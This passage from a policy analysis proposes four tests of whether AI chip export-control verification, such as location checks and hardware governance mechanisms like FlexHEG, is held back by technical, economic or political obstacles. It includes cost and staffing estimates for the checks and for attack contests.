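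The two-year figure for FlexHEG is a forecast from November 2024, and two years later nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system. The forecast was about how long the work would take once funded, and the known funding has been well below what a working version needs, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't refute it. The researchers also assumed substantial political will, so their figure is best read as an estimate of how long the technical work would take if most of the political obstacle were removed.

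The figure also covers a device that engineers could add to existing chips. The longer estimate Ansari cites for meters is for mechanisms that chipmakers build into new chips, so both estimates could be right.

The raters agree on some points, such as that inspectors could start work now but enforcement on the chip itself could not. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ansari and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rely on many of the same studies, including work by RAND, Aarne and Petrie. If those studies contain the same mistake, both sets of ratings probably do too. Nobody in either group attacked a chip or measured how often a mechanism failed, so the ratings are most useful for deciding what to test.

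### Four tests

The tests below would produce evidence that statements and ratings can't. The thresholds are judgements, and a government might reasonably choose others. It should publish its thresholds before each test begins, because otherwise both sides will interpret the results to suit themselves.

| Test | What to measure | Result that would identify an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A paid public attack on a production chip | The cost of defeating each further chip | Technical, if this is less than a smuggler's profit per chip, and remains so after a repair |
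| A pilot of location checks | Unexplained alarms, and the share of planted cases that officials detect | Technical, if more than 5 per cent of chips cause alarms or officials miss more than 10 per cent of planted cases |
| Orders before and after a mandate | Foreign orders, compared with similar orders outside the mandate | Economic, if the mandate reduces orders by more than 5 per cent for a year |
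| The reasons for any missed deadline | Days of delay due to each cause | Whichever obstacle accounts for more than half of the delay |

An attack contest should use chips bought from ordinary stock, so that the manufacturer can't supply specially prepared ones. For location checks, the organisers could ask contestants to copy a chip's private key and answer challenges from a different computer. The winners would then repeat the attack on 20 new chips while observers recorded the time taken, the equipment used and any breakages. This repetition matters most because it would show how much time and money it takes to defeat each additional chip.

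The prize has to compete with what a smuggler would pay for the same flaw. Suppose a smuggler makes $6,000 on each chip. A shipment of 2,400 would then earn $14.4 million. Rewards for hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000, and a researcher who found a reusable flaw would be foolish to sell it for that. A prize of $5 million would be more credible. A mechanism that cost $3,000 per chip to defeat would halve the smuggler's profit, which would make smuggling less attractive but wouldn't end it.

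If nobody wins the prize, the value of that result depends on how many teams seriously tried. Suppose the chip has a flaw, and each capable team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it. Two teams would both miss it 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), while twenty would all miss it about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). The organisers should publish how many teams took part and how much work they did. They should also keep the prize on offer, because AI models are getting better at finding flaws and an earlier result may no longer hold.

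After a successful attack, the manufacturer should have a chance to repair the flaw and enter the chip again, because one attack would not prove that the main obstacle was technical. The technical explanation would be much more convincing if the repaired version and a competitor's design also failed.

The pilot would measure how the system affects honest owners, which an attack contest can't do. It might cover 50,000 lawfully held chips for a year. The chips should be in many buildings and several countries, because those in one building often go silent together, and one bad connection could distort the results. An alarm would count if the owner hadn't explained it within 30 days. With the owners' permission, an outside team would disconnect or move 200 of the chips without telling the people watching for alarms.

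The limit of 5 per cent comes from the amount of work that alarms create. The number of staff needed is

staff = a·N / (g·k)

Here a is the share of chips that cause an unexplained alarm in a year, N is the number of chips, g is the average number of silent chips in one case, and k is the number of cases one person can handle in a year. Suppose N is 4.3 million (the earlier estimate of a year's exports), g is 10, and k is 1,000, or about four cases per working day. BIS would then need about 22 people to handle the cases if 5 per cent of the chips caused alarms, and 129 if 30 per cent did. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 each, the 22 people would cost about $5 million a year.

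If 30 per cent of chips caused alarms, false alarms would be a worse problem than staffing. Assuming that 1 per cent of all chips were smuggled and every one of those caused an alarm, only one alarm in thirty would be genuine, and investigators would soon stop taking alarms seriously. If 5 per cent of chips caused alarms, one in five would be genuine.

This calculation also helps to distinguish a technical obstacle from a regulatory one. If 5 per cent of chips set off alarms and the ten extra employees in the budget office's estimate fell behind, the technology would be working and BIS would need about twelve more people. CSET already recommends a testing period before BIS chooses an approach, and the pilot could be part of that period. Nvidia could provide evidence sooner by publishing how many of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence have appeared to be in the wrong place, and how many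 of those cases were errors.

Measuring lost orders is harder, because Nvidia's sales have been growing so fast that a mandate could cost it customers while its foreign revenue kept rising. A comparison group helps. Since the Act's June text allows different rules for different regions, the Commerce Department could start the checks a year earlier in some countries than in similar ones. The share of orders lost would be

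loss = 1 − (A₁/A₀) / (B₁/B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are orders before and after the mandate in countries that have it, and B₀ and B₁ are orders in countries that don't yet. If orders rose by 20 per cent in the countries with the mandate and 25 per cent in the others, the loss would be 1 − 1.20/1.25, or 4 per cent.

The comparison should use orders and cancellations instead of deliveries. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can deliver a cancelled order to the next customer, so the cancellation won't reduce its revenue. Buyers might place orders early to avoid the mandate, so analysts should leave out the last few months before it begins and the first few after. They would also need to check whether lost buyers chose a Chinese supplier, switched to a neighbouring country or just waited.

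On the earlier assumptions about Nvidia's foreign sales, losing 5 per cent of them would reduce its gross profit by almost $5 billion a year, which would be more than enough to explain its resistance. Lost profit would match the direct cost of the checks if Nvidia lost one sale in a thousand, but the test could not detect so small a loss because ordinary changes in demand would hide it. The industry has warned of a much larger loss, though, and the test could show whether those warnings were right.

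The last test would apply only if Commerce missed one of the Act's deadlines for reporting to Congress, proposing rules or issuing them. Agencies usually explain a delay, but they may give the least embarrassing reason. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could compare the explanation with records of when BIS asked for staff, when they arrived, when the pilot data were ready and how long the rule waited for approval from political appointees. Suppose the final rule was 200 days late because BIS spent 30 days waiting for pilot data, 50 hiring staff and 120 waiting for that approval. The political obstacle would account for 60 per cent of the delay, even if the department blamed its workload.

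A recent deadline extension shows why the records matter. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BIS had given chip designers in allied countries until the end of the year to meet an important compliance deadline, and that experts were worried about staff shortages in export control. Transformer also describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. A lack of staff may explain the extension, but BIS might have granted it even with plenty of staff if the companies had asked for more time or the administration had wanted to avoid a dispute with an ally.

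Congress could get better answers by questioning Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department would write the Act's rules. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him how many people BIS needs for the work and whether he has requested the money. If he has and Congress refuses it, any later staff shortage will have a political cause.

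These tests suit location checks much better than mechanisms that limit what a chip can do. Nobody can hold an attack contest for FlexHEG because there is no complete sealed device to attack. No law requires such a device either, so developers have no legal deadlines to miss. The cheapest way to learn whether engineering is the main obstacle would be to fund several independent teams properly, perhaps with $100 million in total and three years to deliver. If all of them failed, or attackers defeated every design and its repaired version, the case that engineering is the main obstacle would be strong. If one team succeeded and no government or company wanted its design, engineering would no longer be a plausible explanation.

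Even a successful contest would reveal little about whether a mechanism could withstand a hostile state, because a state that found a flaw would keep it secret instead of claiming the prize. Testers can show that a chip is too weak to hold a state to the rules, but they can never be sure that it is strong enough.
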